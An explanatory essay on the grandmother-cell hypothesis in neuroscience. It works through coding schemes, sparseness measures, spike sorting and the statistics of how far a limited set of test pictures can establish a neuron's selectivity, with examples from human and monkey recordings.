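# Grandmother cells and the untested stimulus: how far can a neuron's selectivity be known?

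## What a grandmother cell is and how single neurons are recorded

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that codes for one familiar person, object or category and for nothing else. The name comes from the stock example of a cell that fires only when someone sees their grandmother. Most specialists doubt that brains identify things this way. In *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, Bowers, Martin and Gale dispute what they describe as the majority view, that the visual system identifies a face by a pattern of activity over many neurons, each of which also helps to represent many other things. The idea of grandmother cells has still lasted half a century, and interest in it revived in 2005, when researchers recording from epilepsy patients reported a neuron that fired to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston.

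The "nothing else" in the definition is hard to verify because an experimenter can show a patient perhaps a hundred pictures in a sitting, and the patient can recognise many thousands of things.

### The idea from James to Barlow

The earliest precursor of the grandmother cell is the "pontifical" cell, which William James described in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) as a single neuron to which consciousness is attached and on which all the other cells act. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, treats it as the extreme case of convergence, in which many neurons send their signals to one. In 1940 the physiologist Charles Sherrington rejected the idea in favour of "a million-fold democracy whose each unit is a cell".

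Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist, came much closer to the modern idea in *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967). He proposed that single neurons, which he called gnostic units, stand for whole perceptions such as a face, a hand or a place. Gross traces this proposal to work that few people at the time read together. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that cells at successive stages of visual cortex respond to more and more specific patterns while tolerating more change in where the pattern falls, and Konorski extended this progression to later stages. He also knew that monkeys with damage to the inferotemporal cortex, a region low on the side of the brain, become bad at telling things apart by sight. And he had seen patients with agnosia, who can see things but not recognise them, though sometimes the problem affects only one class of thing. So he grouped his units into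 "gnostic fields", one per class, and predicted that destroying a field would eliminate recognition of that class.

Jerry Lettvin of MIT had not heard of Konorski's proposal when he told his students the story that gave the grandmother cell its name. In the story, a neurosurgeon in the Urals, Akakhi Akakhievitch, finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether alive or stuffed, upside down or in caricature. He removes all of them from the brain of a patient named Portnoy, who afterward remembers his mother's red dress and blintzes but not who wore the dress or cooked the blintzes. Akakhievitch then moves on to grandmother cells. Gross dates the story to both 1967 and "around 1969". The later date looks right, because the patient is the hero of Philip Roth's *Portnoy's Complaint*, published in 1969.

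The joke is inconsistent about whether the cells represent an individual or a category. They respond to any mother, yet Portnoy loses only the concept of his own mother and keeps the general concept of one. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, finds the same inconsistency in the later scientific literature, and Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, explicitly counts cells for categories such as animals or houses as grandmother cells.

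Horace Barlow objected in 1972 that one cell could not carry all the aspects of a percept. In *Single Units and Sensation*, he proposed instead that a percept is the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each conveying about as much as a word. He called them cardinal cells because cardinals rank below the pope and are more numerous.

These proposals differ in how many cells they assign to each thing. James proposed one cell for all of experience. Konorski and Lettvin proposed many duplicate cells for each thing, so any one of the 18,000 mother cells would do, and losing a few would not matter. Barlow's cardinal cells each represent something different. The sight of a grandmother laughing in a red hat might involve one cell for her face, another for the laugh and another for the hat, and no single cell would amount to the percept. Critics most often attack the idea of a single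 neuron per grandmother, which none of these writers defended.

In 1979 Hubel and Wiesel, whose work had started much of this research, asked whether one should expect to find a cell for some very particular item in the end. Barwich quotes them as writing, "we doubt there is such a cell, but we have no good alternative".

### Localist, sparse and distributed codes

Suppose six neurons, each either on (1) or off (0), have to represent the faces of people someone knows. Here are three ways to do this, with the neurons numbered from left to right.

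| Face shown | Localist | Sparse distributed | Dense distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 1 0 0 |
| Father | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 |
| Neighbour | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 |
| Postman | 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 |

In a localist code the activity of one neuron is enough to say who is present, and each neuron belongs to one item. Földiák and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, compare it to a computer keyboard without its Shift and Control keys, where each key stands for one character. In a distributed code each item is a pattern over several neurons, and each neuron takes part in several items. Neuron 1 in the last column is on for both the grandmother and the father, so its activity alone cannot settle which of them is there. A distributed code is dense when about half the neurons are on for any item,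 and sparse when only a small fraction are. (Two out of six is sparse only by the standards of a toy.)

The codes differ in how many people they can represent. Six neurons can represent six people under the localist scheme, 15 if each person is assigned a different pair of neurons, and up to 64 if any pattern is allowed. A hundred neurons can represent a hundred people under the localist scheme, but about 75 million if each person is assigned a different set of five active neurons.

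However, a localist code and a distributed one can have the same number of active neurons. For example, a code could give each face two neurons of its own, with the grandmother as 1 1 0 0 0 0, the father as 0 0 1 1 0 0 and the neighbour as 0 0 0 0 1 1. This code is as sparse as the one in the middle column, with two neurons active per face, but it is fully localist because no neuron serves two people. In a distributed code the patterns for different people overlap, which is hard to see from a small test. Neuron 4 in the table fires for exactly one of the four faces under both the localist and the sparse code. Under the localist code it will never fire for anyone else, but under the sparse code it belongs to five of the fifteen possible pairs of neurons, so four more people could make it fire.

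Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, says that local codes allow very fast learning without interference. Linking the grandmother to a name means strengthening one connection, and nothing learned about the father changes. A local code can also represent several items at once without confusion. Dense codes have vast capacity, but most of it is useless because nobody lives long enough to fill it. They also learn slowly, and new memories disturb old ones. Sparse codes sit in between and have a little of each problem. If the grandmother and the postman arrive together, neurons 1, 2, 3 and 5 in the middle column switch on. These include the father's pair, 1 and 3, so the father seems to be present too. Földiák calls a falsely signalled item like this a "ghost".

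### Selectivity, invariance and two kinds of sparseness

A neuron is selective if few of the tested stimuli drive it. It is invariant if it responds similarly to different presentations of the same item. A neuron can easily have one property without the other. A cell that fires to only one photograph of the grandmother is extremely selective but not invariant, and it may be responding to something in the background. A cell that fires to every face at every angle is invariant, but its firing doesn't distinguish one person from another. A grandmother cell needs both properties, and testing for them competes for the limited number of stimuli in an experiment, since showing ten photographs of one actress leaves less room for photographs of other people.

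Gross notes that the grandmother cell was originally multimodal, so it should have responded to a voice as well as a face, and that the term was later used mostly for visual cases. Neurons in the human medial temporal lobe now called concept cells fit the original multimodal sense. They respond to very different presentations of one person, place or thing among those tested, including pictures and the written or spoken name. The label "concept cell" describes the responses an experimenter observed, not how the cell would respond to untested stimuli.

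"Sparseness" has two meanings, and mixing them up has caused much trouble. The sparseness of a single neuron, written *a*, is the fraction of stimuli to which it responds, found by reading down its entries in the table. Population sparseness is the fraction of neurons that respond to a given stimulus, found by reading across a row. For both, a smaller number means a sparser code. Földiák points out that the two must agree on average, because both are calculated from the same ones in the table. In the middle column, every face activates a third of the neurons, and the average neuron responds to a third of the faces. This average hides wide variation, since three neurons respond to half the faces, two to a quarter, and neuron 6 to none.

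Selective neurons don't guarantee a sparse response either. If all six neurons fired for the grandmother and nobody else, each would be perfectly selective, but her face would still activate the entire population.

Real neurons are not simply on or off, so for firing rates researchers use a graded version of *a*. Rolls (2017), in *Cortical coding*, gives it for a neuron tested with *S* stimuli, where *r*ₛ is the mean rate to stimulus *s*:

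a = (Σ rₛ / S)² ÷ (Σ rₛ² / S)

This measure is the square of the average rate divided by the average of the squared rates. A neuron that fires equally to every stimulus scores 1. One that fires at the same rate to *k* of the *S* stimuli and is silent for the rest scores *k*/*S*, the fraction of stimuli that it responds to. A neuron that responds to only one stimulus out of 100 therefore scores 0.01.

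The value of *a* depends on whether one subtracts background firing. Suppose a neuron fires at 5 spikes per second for 99 pictures and at 25 for the hundredth. With raw rates, *a* is about 0.87, as it might be for a neuron that responds to nearly every picture. Subtracting the 5 background spikes per second lowers it to 0.01. Rolls defends using raw rates on the ground that they are what the next neuron receives, and he reports the subtracted version separately as "response sparseness". Two papers can therefore report very different sparseness for the same region even if their recordings are identical.

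### The classic objections

The oldest objection to grandmother cells is that there are too few neurons. *N* neurons in a localist code can represent at most *N* items, and Földiák argues that an animal can distinguish far more states of the world than there are neurons even in the primate cortex. The strength of this objection depends on what needs its own cell. There would be too few neurons if the grandmother needed separate cells for being in profile, weeping and wearing a hat, but one invariant cell covers all her views. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers's correction that the hypothesis assigns cells to familiar things and represents passing events and sentences with combinations of those cells. On this account, the shortage is much less obvious.

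Another worry is that the death of one neuron would leave a person unable to recognise their grandmother. Konorski and Lettvin had answered this before most people raised it, by supposing that each such cell has many copies. Földiák shows how little redundancy is needed. If a unit works 99% of the time, at least one of two units that fail independently will work 99.99% of the time. Thomas and French found no reported patient who had lost the ability to recognise exactly one familiar person or object, and they take this as evidence that such cells, if they exist, do little for recognition. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if the copies are numerous and scattered among the copies for other people, a stroke or injury would be unlikely to remove all of one set and spare the rest.

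The objection from generalisation seems to me the most serious for a purely localist brain.

 

As Földiák and Endres explain, if the cells for two items don't overlap, nothing learned about one item carries over to the other, so an animal burned by one stove learns nothing about the next. The code also needs an unused neuron to represent each new object. The usual solution is to put the localist cells at the top of a hierarchy, as Konorski did, and use distributed codes in the lower stages to represent similarity. Anyone who adopts this solution can no longer claim that localist cells do everything.

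None of these arguments says what any particular neuron responds to. For that someone has to put an electrode next to it.

### Where the electrodes go

Visual signals pass from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head, where neurons respond to edges and bars at particular angles and places. The signals then pass through further areas, including V2 and V4, to the inferotemporal cortex, the last mainly visual stage. Thomas and French describe how each stage pools input from neurons in the one before, so that by the inferotemporal cortex cells respond best to complex images and keep responding when an image changes in position, size or colour.

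The medial temporal lobe is further along the visual pathway and deeper in the brain. It consists of the hippocampus, amygdala, entorhinal cortex and parahippocampal cortex, which are important for memory. It also receives signals from the other senses, which is why a spoken name can make a cell there fire. Much of the monkey work relevant to grandmother cells comes from the inferotemporal cortex. The best-known human work comes from the medial temporal lobe, because surgeons place electrodes there in some epilepsy patients to find where seizures begin. A difference between the monkey and human results may therefore reflect the species or the brain region.

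### From a voltage to a response

A microelectrode is a very thin insulated wire with a bare tip. When a nearby neuron fires, the voltage outside the cell changes for about a thousandth of a second, and the tip picks up this spike along with the other activity around it. According to *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* (Rey and colleagues, 2015), neurons within about 50 micrometres of the tip produce spikes large enough for software to tell one cell from another. Between about 50 and 140 micrometres, spikes still rise above the noise but can't be assigned to individual cells. Beyond that, they are lost in the noise. If neurons were spread evenly, there would be about twenty in the middle region for every one within 50 micrometres.

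Spike sorting separates the recorded trace into the activity of individual neurons. The software first filters the signal, typically keeping frequencies between 300 and 3,000 hertz, and marks each moment when the voltage crosses a threshold. *Single unit action potentials in humans and the effect of seizure activity* (2015) set this threshold at about four standard deviations of the background noise. The software then groups the spikes by shape, and each group is called a unit. Shape can help identify a neuron because it depends on the cell's branching and its position relative to the electrode, as the neuroscientist Rodrigo Quian Quiroga explains in The Scientist's *Computer programs sift through spikes in nerve cells activity*.

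A person usually decides whether a unit is one neuron (a single unit) or several (a multi-unit). *Learning of anticipatory responses in single neurons* (2015) judged this by eye from how uniform the spikes were, how far they stood above the noise and how they were spaced in time. Spacing matters because a neuron can't fire again for a brief time after each spike, called the refractory period. The paper required that fewer than 1% of the gaps between a single unit's spikes be 3 milliseconds or shorter.

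That test is weakest for neurons that fire rarely, which are the ones of interest here. If two cells each fire once a second, independently of each other, the chance that one fires within 3 milliseconds after a spike from the other is about 0.3%, so their merged spikes easily pass the test. The merged spikes of three such cells pass too. *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?* (Pedreira et al., 2012) describes a simulation, in which the source of each spike was known, where an operator accepted a cluster of spikes from three neurons as a single unit.

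Such a merger can make neurons look less selective than they are. Three perfect grandmother cells, sorted as one unit, look like a single cell that responds to three people. A unit that responds to two stimuli could therefore be one neuron that responds to both or two neurons that each respond to one. Pedreira and colleagues also show that neurons that fire very rarely may never form a cluster, so these silent cells are not counted.

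These methods record a modest number of neurons. *Theta-phase locking of single neurons during human spatial memory* (2025) reports 1,025 units on 649 wires in 27 sessions with 18 patients, or about 38 units a session. It treats units from different sessions as independent, so the total may count some neurons more than once.

To decide whether a unit responds to a picture, the experimenter shows the picture several times, counts the unit's spikes in a window after it appears, and compares the count with the baseline, the rate when no picture is on the screen. Rolls puts that baseline at several spikes per second in the neocortex and about 0.75 in the main cells of the hippocampus, where even a short burst stands out. A picture that raises the rate above a chosen threshold is called an effective stimulus.

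The choice of threshold affects how selective a neuron appears. For example, a neuron might have a baseline of 4 spikes per second with a standard deviation of 2, and fire at 30 spikes per second for the grandmother, 12 for an aunt, 9 for a neighbour and 4 for everyone else. With a threshold of five standard deviations above baseline, only the response to the grandmother counts. At three, the response to the aunt also counts, and at two, so does the response to the neighbour. A strict threshold guards against mistaking chance fluctuations for responses, a real risk with a hundred pictures and dozens of units, but it also makes a neuron with graded responses look as if it responds to only one person.

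Földiák observes that researchers who cannot find a cell's preferred stimulus move on to the next cell, so the most selective cells are the most likely to go unreported. He also says that even if a reported cell responded to very few of the stimuli shown, this is not conclusive evidence of extremely narrow tuning, because nobody knows how the cell would have responded to stimuli that were not shown.

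## Calculation: what a limited set of stimuli can and cannot prove

The statement "this neuron responds only to Jennifer Aniston" contains two claims. The first is that Aniston drives the cell, which an experimenter can establish by showing her picture a few times. The second is that no other person, place or thing the patient could recognise drives it. One other effective stimulus would refute the second claim, but proving it would require testing every alternative.

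*Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland's reply to Bowers's defence of grandmother cells, concludes that without testing everything, an experimenter can only estimate how sparse a cell's responses are within the sample. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and Christof Koch, who found the Aniston neuron, concede in Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* that a neuron that fired to one person might also have fired to something they did not show. The day after finding the Aniston neuron, they showed the patient many more pictures related to Aniston, and the cell also fired to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*.

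In an experiment, a response to a second stimulus does not conclusively refute the claim that a neuron is a grandmother cell, because spike counts fluctuate. If chance pushes a cell over the response threshold once in every thousand pictures, a test with 10,000 pictures will produce about ten false alarms, and a perfect grandmother cell will seem to fail the test. Researchers also dispute what a second response would refute. Plaut and McClelland quote Bowers as holding that the critical question is whether a neuron codes for more than one thing, and that it may respond to several things while coding for one. The calculations below concern responses only.

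Veterinary epidemiologists face the same problem when they try to show that a herd is free of an infection, and their method also works for neurons. As Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, absolute proof would require testing every animal with a perfect test, and neither condition is achievable. Epidemiologists therefore test the weaker claim that the infection is rarer than some low prevalence they choose. They calculate how likely a sample with no positive results would be if the infection were at least that common, and if the probability is very low, they conclude that the infection is rarer.

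### What a hundred pictures can rule out

Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 distinct items, so the stimulus universe *U* is 10,000. An experimenter shows 100 of them, picked at random, and exactly one drives the neuron. Now suppose that 50 other items would also have driven it. Each of those 50 had about a 99% chance of being left out, so the chance that all 50 were left out is about 0.99⁵⁰, or 60%. An experimenter who finds one effective item for a cell that responds to 51 will therefore, more often than not, find no others.

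The same reasoning gives a limit on how many effective stimuli a cell could have. If a fraction *p* of the universe drives the cell, one random picture fails to drive it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random pictures all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no response satisfies:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. The picture that the neuron responded to doesn't count towards *n*, so *n* is 99 and the limit is about 3%, or 300 items out of 10,000.

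Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, trace it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In their example, a hospital moves 100 low-risk patients to beds without heart monitors and none comes to harm, but the true risk could still be as high as 3%. A 3% limit is very loose for a neuron. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, give the sparseness of a grandmother cell as *a* = 1/*U*, which here is 0.01%, 300 times smaller than that limit.

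The limit is a worst case, and a best guess would be lower. For no responses in 99 trials, Quigley and his co-authors suggest an estimate of 2/(5*n*) rather than zero, which they regard as unjustified after so few trials. That would put the number of other effective items at about 40. The 5% is the chance that a cell with 300 other effective items would pass the test, not the chance that a cell which passed has 300 others. Calculating the second chance requires knowing how common such cells are, and the Bayesian estimates from patient data are an attempt to find out.

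### The cost of finding one more

The 3% limit improves slowly as the experimenter adds pictures. If only one other item in the universe drives the cell, the chance of finding it equals the share of the universe that the experimenter shows. A 95% chance requires showing 95% of the universe, or about 9,500 pictures.

Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, describe a typical session as lasting about half an hour, with about 100 pictures each shown for one second and repeated six times. The sessions that Waydo and colleagues analysed averaged 88 pictures. The table assumes 90 pictures per half hour, a universe of 10,000 items, and a cell that responds every time an effective item appears.

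| Other items that drive the cell | Chance that 99 other pictures miss them all | Other pictures needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one | Recording time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 9,500 | 53 hours |
| 10 | 90% | 2,600 | 14 hours |
| 50 | 60% | 580 | 3 hours |
| 100 | 37% | 290 | 1.6 hours |
| 300 | 5% | 100 | half an hour |

One session is enough to rule out a cell with hundreds of effective stimuli, and an afternoon would usually reveal one with fifty. Telling a cell with two effective stimuli from a cell with one takes 53 hours, and the electrode has to stay beside the same neuron throughout. At four hours of pictures a day, the test would take 13 days, and patients keep their electrodes for a few days to a couple of weeks, according to Rey and colleagues. Showing each picture once instead of six times would cut the total to about nine hours, but it would then be hard to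 tell a real response from a chance burst.

### What the formulas leave out

All of these figures assume that pictures are drawn at random, but experimenters don't choose them that way. Rey and colleagues fit the set to each patient's background and preferences, because neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond more readily to things that matter to the patient. Quian Quiroga (2013), in *Searching for the Jennifer Aniston Neuron*, recalls showing a patient obsessed with the *Rocky* films one character after another until a neuron responded to Mr. T. Such a set should produce more responses than a random one, so the measured fraction of effective stimuli would be higher than the fraction among all possible stimuli.

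Using mostly unrelated pictures is another departure from randomness, but it has the opposite effect, because it hides a cell's effective stimuli if they are related to one another. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (Magyar and Collins, 2014) describes the pictures in a screening session as mostly unrelated. If a cell fires to all six leads of *Friends* and the experimenter includes one actor from each programme, the set will always miss the other five, whereas a random set would miss them about 95% of the time. The set may also leave out a whole class of stimuli. Magyar and Collins suggest that a cell which almost never responds to famous people might respond much more often to musical tunes, in which case a 3% limit calculated from photographs would not apply to tunes.

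Selecting neurons because they responded to something also introduces a bias. Suppose a brain region contains equal numbers of two kinds of cell: grandmother cells, which each respond to one picture out of 10,000, and broader cells, which each respond to 51. If a session uses 100 of those pictures, chosen at random, a grandmother cell has a 1% chance of responding. A broader cell has about a 31% chance of responding to exactly one picture. Among cells that responded to only one picture, broader cells will outnumber grandmother cells by about 31 to 1, although the recordings look the same for both. Grandmother cells would have to be about 31 times as common as broader cells in the region to make up half of this group.

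Magyar and Collins conclude from patient data that the neurons that respond are an extremely biased sample of those recorded. Because of this bias, a cell that responded to one picture is probably less selective than it looks, but the typical neuron in the region is probably more selective than the cells that responded, because most highly selective cells were never tested with a stimulus that activates them and were counted as unresponsive.

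Striking examples of selectivity may be rare. Plaut and McClelland discuss a recording from monkeys in which one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one face out of 27 and weakly to another. They ask what the remaining cells are for. A defender of localist codes would naturally answer that they code for faces outside the set of 27. But then those faces might also have activated the selective neuron.

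The 3% limit also applies only to responses strong enough to cross the threshold. Magyar and Collins describe a hippocampal neuron that fired strongly to a picture of a soaring eagle and weakly, but above zero, to the other pictures. Those weak responses count as no response. When Waydo and colleagues lowered their threshold from five standard deviations above baseline to three, their average estimate of *a* more than doubled. Even a picture that usually evokes a strong response can miss the threshold by chance. If an effective picture crosses it only 70% of the time, testing 99 pictures gives about as much evidence as testing 69 that always cross it when effective, and the limit rises from 3% to about 4.3%, or some 430 items.

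The limit stays at 3% whatever the size of the universe, but the number of items it allows grows with that size. The Scientific American article puts the number of concepts that a typical person remembers at no more than 10,000. Waydo and colleagues use an older estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 recognisable objects. Magyar and Collins think the true figure could easily be hundreds of thousands or millions, because they count individual memories as well as objects. A 3% limit allows 300 items in a universe of 10,000, 900 in one of 30,000, and 30,000 in one of a million.

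Even an agreed list of people would not settle the number of stimuli, since each person appears in many views, settings and voices. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, a 2021 review, the Aniston neuron did not respond when Aniston stood next to her former husband, Brad Pitt. If a second person can prevent a response, a second person might also trigger one, so an experimenter would have to test combinations as well as individuals. A cell might also fire to something that was never on the screen, since Magyar and Collins note that people can recall things from internal cues with no matching stimulus present.

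### Missing a stimulus and misnaming one

Suppose a neuron responds to only one photograph in a session, a picture of the footballer Diego Maradona, and the experimenter labels the neuron a "Maradona cell". The label could be wrong in two ways. The cell might also fire to something that was not in the set, such as the Eiffel Tower, which is the error the calculations above address. Or it might fire to the photograph because of something other than Maradona. Quian Quiroga, who found such a cell in a soccer fan, lists the green turf, the colours of the Argentine team, the motion implied by the pose and the ball as possible causes.

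He dealt with this by showing Maradona in different places, postures and clothes against different backgrounds. The cell kept responding, which makes turf and shirt colours very unlikely explanations. A handful of well-chosen pictures can correct this kind of mistake, whereas finding a missed stimulus may take thousands. But the extra pictures of Maradona leave less room in the set for other stimuli, so guarding against mislabelling the cell makes it more likely that something else it responds to will be missed.

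Plaut and McClelland describe a case in which both errors occur. A cell that responds to only one face in a small set may be responding to a feature that no other face in the set has. If that feature is a heavy moustache, it is wrong to name the cell after that person, and every other man with a heavy moustache is a stimulus the test missed.

Different photographs of the same person are less useful for determining which concept a cell represents. A cell that fires to seven pictures of Aniston might represent the actress, her character Rachel, or *Friends*. To choose between these, an experimenter needs pictures that match some of them but not others, such as Aniston in an unrelated film, Kudrow in a scene from *Friends*, or the *Friends* set with nobody in it. Nautilus' *Finding the Concept That Is Jennifer Aniston in My Brain* favours the character. That reading fits the cell's failure to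 fire when Aniston was with Pitt, but it doesn't explain the response to Kudrow, who is neither Aniston nor Rachel. Kudrow may have reminded the patient of Rachel, but she could equally have reminded the patient of Aniston, so the response to her doesn't favour either interpretation. Magyar and Collins add another candidate, a memory of a particular show in which Aniston appeared.

Any set of pictures that a neuron responds to will fit some name. The Scientific American article offers "the two blond women from *Friends*" for the Aniston neuron and "the Jedis from *Star Wars*" for a cell that fired to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, and it treats the choice between narrow and broad names as a semantic issue. This seems too quick, because the names make different predictions about pictures that nobody has shown. A cell for the two blond women of *Friends* should not respond to the other four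 leads or to blond women in other programmes, while a cell for *Friends* should respond to all six leads. These predictions are useful only if the experimenter fixes the name before showing the next pictures, since an experimenter who can widen the name after every new response can never be wrong. How broad a name can be before it no longer names one thing is a separate question, which pictures alone may not answer.

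### When extrapolation is legitimate

An experimenter can draw conclusions about unseen stimuli by sampling at random from a defined set. Before recording, the experimenter would list every item in a large catalogue that the patient can recognise. Grandmother cell theory covers only familiar items, as Bowers stresses in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, so this list is easier to define. The experimenter would then fix the response threshold, use one set of pictures to find a responsive cell, and test that cell on a second set drawn at random from the list.

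The second set removes much of the selection problem, because the response that drew attention to the cell no longer counts as evidence about its selectivity. If the cell responds to nothing but the named item across 300 new pictures, which take about 100 minutes to test, the limit falls to 1% of the list. This holds even if the cell's effective stimuli are all related, because the pictures are drawn at random. In a list of 10,000 items, the cell could still respond to 100. If a laboratory tests 40 cells that each respond to exactly 1% of the list, about two will pass by chance. A paper that reported only the cells that passed would therefore bring back the selection problem.

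Magyar and Collins gain far more statistical power by pooling the data. They count each pairing of a neuron with a picture as one trial, which gives them hundreds of thousands of trials. Pooling can show how selective a region's neurons tend to be, but it cannot establish how selective any particular neuron is.

Random sampling is a slow way to find a counterexample. Meletis and colleagues describe how veterinary programmes first test the animals most likely to carry an infection. Similarly, researchers testing whether a cell responds only to one actress can try her co-stars before bridges and dogs, which makes them more likely to disprove a false claim early. If the cell responds to none of these other pictures, however, the simple 3/*n* limit no longer applies, because the pictures were not a random sample of the list.

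The alternative to sampling is a tested model of what drives the cell. Researchers don't need to show a neuron in primary visual cortex an edge at every angle, because its response rises and falls smoothly around a preferred angle, and a curve through a dozen measurements predicts the rest. Plaut and McClelland explain that units in artificial networks tend to behave this way because they add up weighted inputs, so a pattern similar to one that drives a unit will usually drive it too. To justify extrapolation, a model of the cell would have to predict its responses to new pictures, including strong responses to some that look nothing like the picture that first drove it.

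Similarity is a weaker guide for the neurons in question. Plaut and McClelland add that the tendency fades in tasks such as recognising faces or words, where similar inputs need different responses. They also cite recordings from rodents in which one hippocampal neuron fired in completely different places in two very similar environments. Magyar and Collins describe a scheme in which a small group of cells jointly represents a concept, and no cell represents a feature of it. Each cell may belong to the groups for several concepts. In a small test, such a cell would look much like a grandmother cell, and knowing one concept that drove it would not help predict the others.

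The main evidence for something more orderly is the Scientific American article's observation that when a concept cell fires to a second concept, the two tend to be closely related. A model built on a patient's associations might then predict which untested items would make the cell fire. But in the session that revealed the response to Kudrow, the researchers had added many pictures related to Aniston, so they were most likely to find a second stimulus that was related to her.

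## Recordings from monkeys shown fixed sets of pictures

Experimenters can show a monkey far more pictures than a patient has time to see, and they can record from the same monkey for months. This makes monkeys natural subjects in a search for neurons that respond to only one thing. But experimenters found one of the most famous selective neurons in monkeys by accident, after the stimuli they had planned failed to make it respond.

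### The hand cell

Around 1969, Charles Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender were recording from the inferotemporal cortex of macaques. The monkeys were paralysed, under nitrous oxide, and facing a translucent screen. Nobody knew what would make these neurons fire, so the team mainly used simple stimuli such as slits and rectangles of light. *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque* reports that one neuron responded to none of the light stimuli, then fired vigorously when the team waved a hand at the screen.

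They spent the next 12 hours testing this one cell with paper cutouts. When they ranked the shapes by how strongly the neuron fired, the order matched how much each shape looked to them like the shadow of a monkey's hand, and no simple physical property explained it. The neuron fired strongly when the fingers pointed up or sideways, but very little when they pointed down, which is not how a monkey usually sees its own hand.

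Gross resisted the label "hand cell", according to Zimmer (2009), though others often cited his work in support of grandmother cells. His caution was reasonable, because twelve hours of testing with cutouts can show which features of a hand affect the neuron's response, but gives little evidence of whether it would also fire in response to a particular branch or another monkey's face.

The team might have recorded the neuron as unresponsive if nobody had waved a hand. Similarly, another cell did not respond to the standard light and dark stimuli. It responded strongly when the team tried some coloured slides, and they worked out that it needed red or orange.

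Visual stimuli changed the firing of 82% of the 205 neurons recorded in the main part of the inferotemporal cortex. Gross and colleagues warn in a footnote that this figure is probably too high, because they left out cells that they lost before finishing the tests, and showing that a cell responds often took less time than showing that it doesn't. Some of the unresponsive cells may have had no visual role, and others may have needed a stimulus that nobody tried. When the animal's brain waves became slow and large, even neurons that had been responding well gave little or no response until a sound, touch or smell roused the animal.

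The cells that did respond raise a similar problem, because a limited stimulus set can make a neuron look less selective than it is, as well as more selective. Gross and colleagues called their usual stimulus set "impoverished" and suggested that cells which seemed unselective might have had complex preferred stimuli that the team never found. A neuron that fires modestly to any bar of light looks broadly tuned until someone finds an object that makes it fire ten times as fast.

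Desimone, Albright and colleagues (1984), in *Stimulus-selective properties of inferior temporal neurons in the macaque*, carried out the first systematic survey with both simple and complex stimuli, including models of flowers, snakes, hands and faces. The responses of hand and face neurons depended on the arrangement of many specific features, and their selectivity survived changes in size and position. This makes it unlikely that such cells respond merely to an edge or a patch of texture found in hands, but it leaves open what else might drive them.

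### One face out of 27

The neuron that Plaut and McClelland discuss comes from a 1992 study by Malcolm Young and Shigeru Yamane. It was the one neuron in about 850 that responded strongly to only one of 27 faces. Even if one ignores its weak response to a second face, the other 26 faces are a small sample. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a neuron that responds to 11% of all faces still has a 5% chance of responding to none of 26 random ones.

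Finding only one such neuron in 850 is weak evidence against grandmother cells, because a region full of them would produce about as many. Suppose that a monkey can recognise 10,000 things and that every neuron in the region responds to exactly one of them. The chance that a given neuron's item is among the 27 faces is then 0.27%, so about two of the 850 neurons should respond.

The responses of the other neurons are hard to reconcile with that interpretation. If they were all grandmother cells, almost every one should have been silent for all 27 faces. Young and Yamane instead described a sparse population code, in which each face activates a group of neurons that also help represent other faces.

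### How broadly face neurons respond

Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli in the Primate Temporal Visual Cortex*, measured such breadth of response directly. They showed two awake macaques 68 pictures, 23 of human or monkey faces and 45 of other things, mostly natural scenes and food. They tested 14 neurons with the full set, each chosen because it responded more than twice as strongly to the most effective face as to the most effective non-face picture.

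Responses to the faces were graded. One neuron, with a baseline of 20 spikes per second, fired very strongly to two faces and moderately to several others, while some faces reduced its firing below baseline. Most of the scenes had almost no effect. Ranking the same faces by response strength gave a different order for another neuron, so the two neurons together would give more information about who was present than either would alone.

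Rolls and Tovee summarised each neuron with the graded version of *a*, often called the Treves-Rolls measure: (mean rate)² ÷ mean(rate²). Squaring gives extra weight to high rates, so one large response among many zeros makes *a* small, but *a* rises quickly if the neuron also responds weakly to everything else. The table shows a made-up neuron that fires at 100 spikes per second to one of the 68 pictures and at a constant lower rate to the other 67.

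| Rate to each of the other 67 pictures (spikes per second) | a |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.83 |

A neuron that fires ten times as fast to one face as to any other picture therefore scores 0.52, slightly more than a neuron that fires equally to half the pictures and not at all to the rest.

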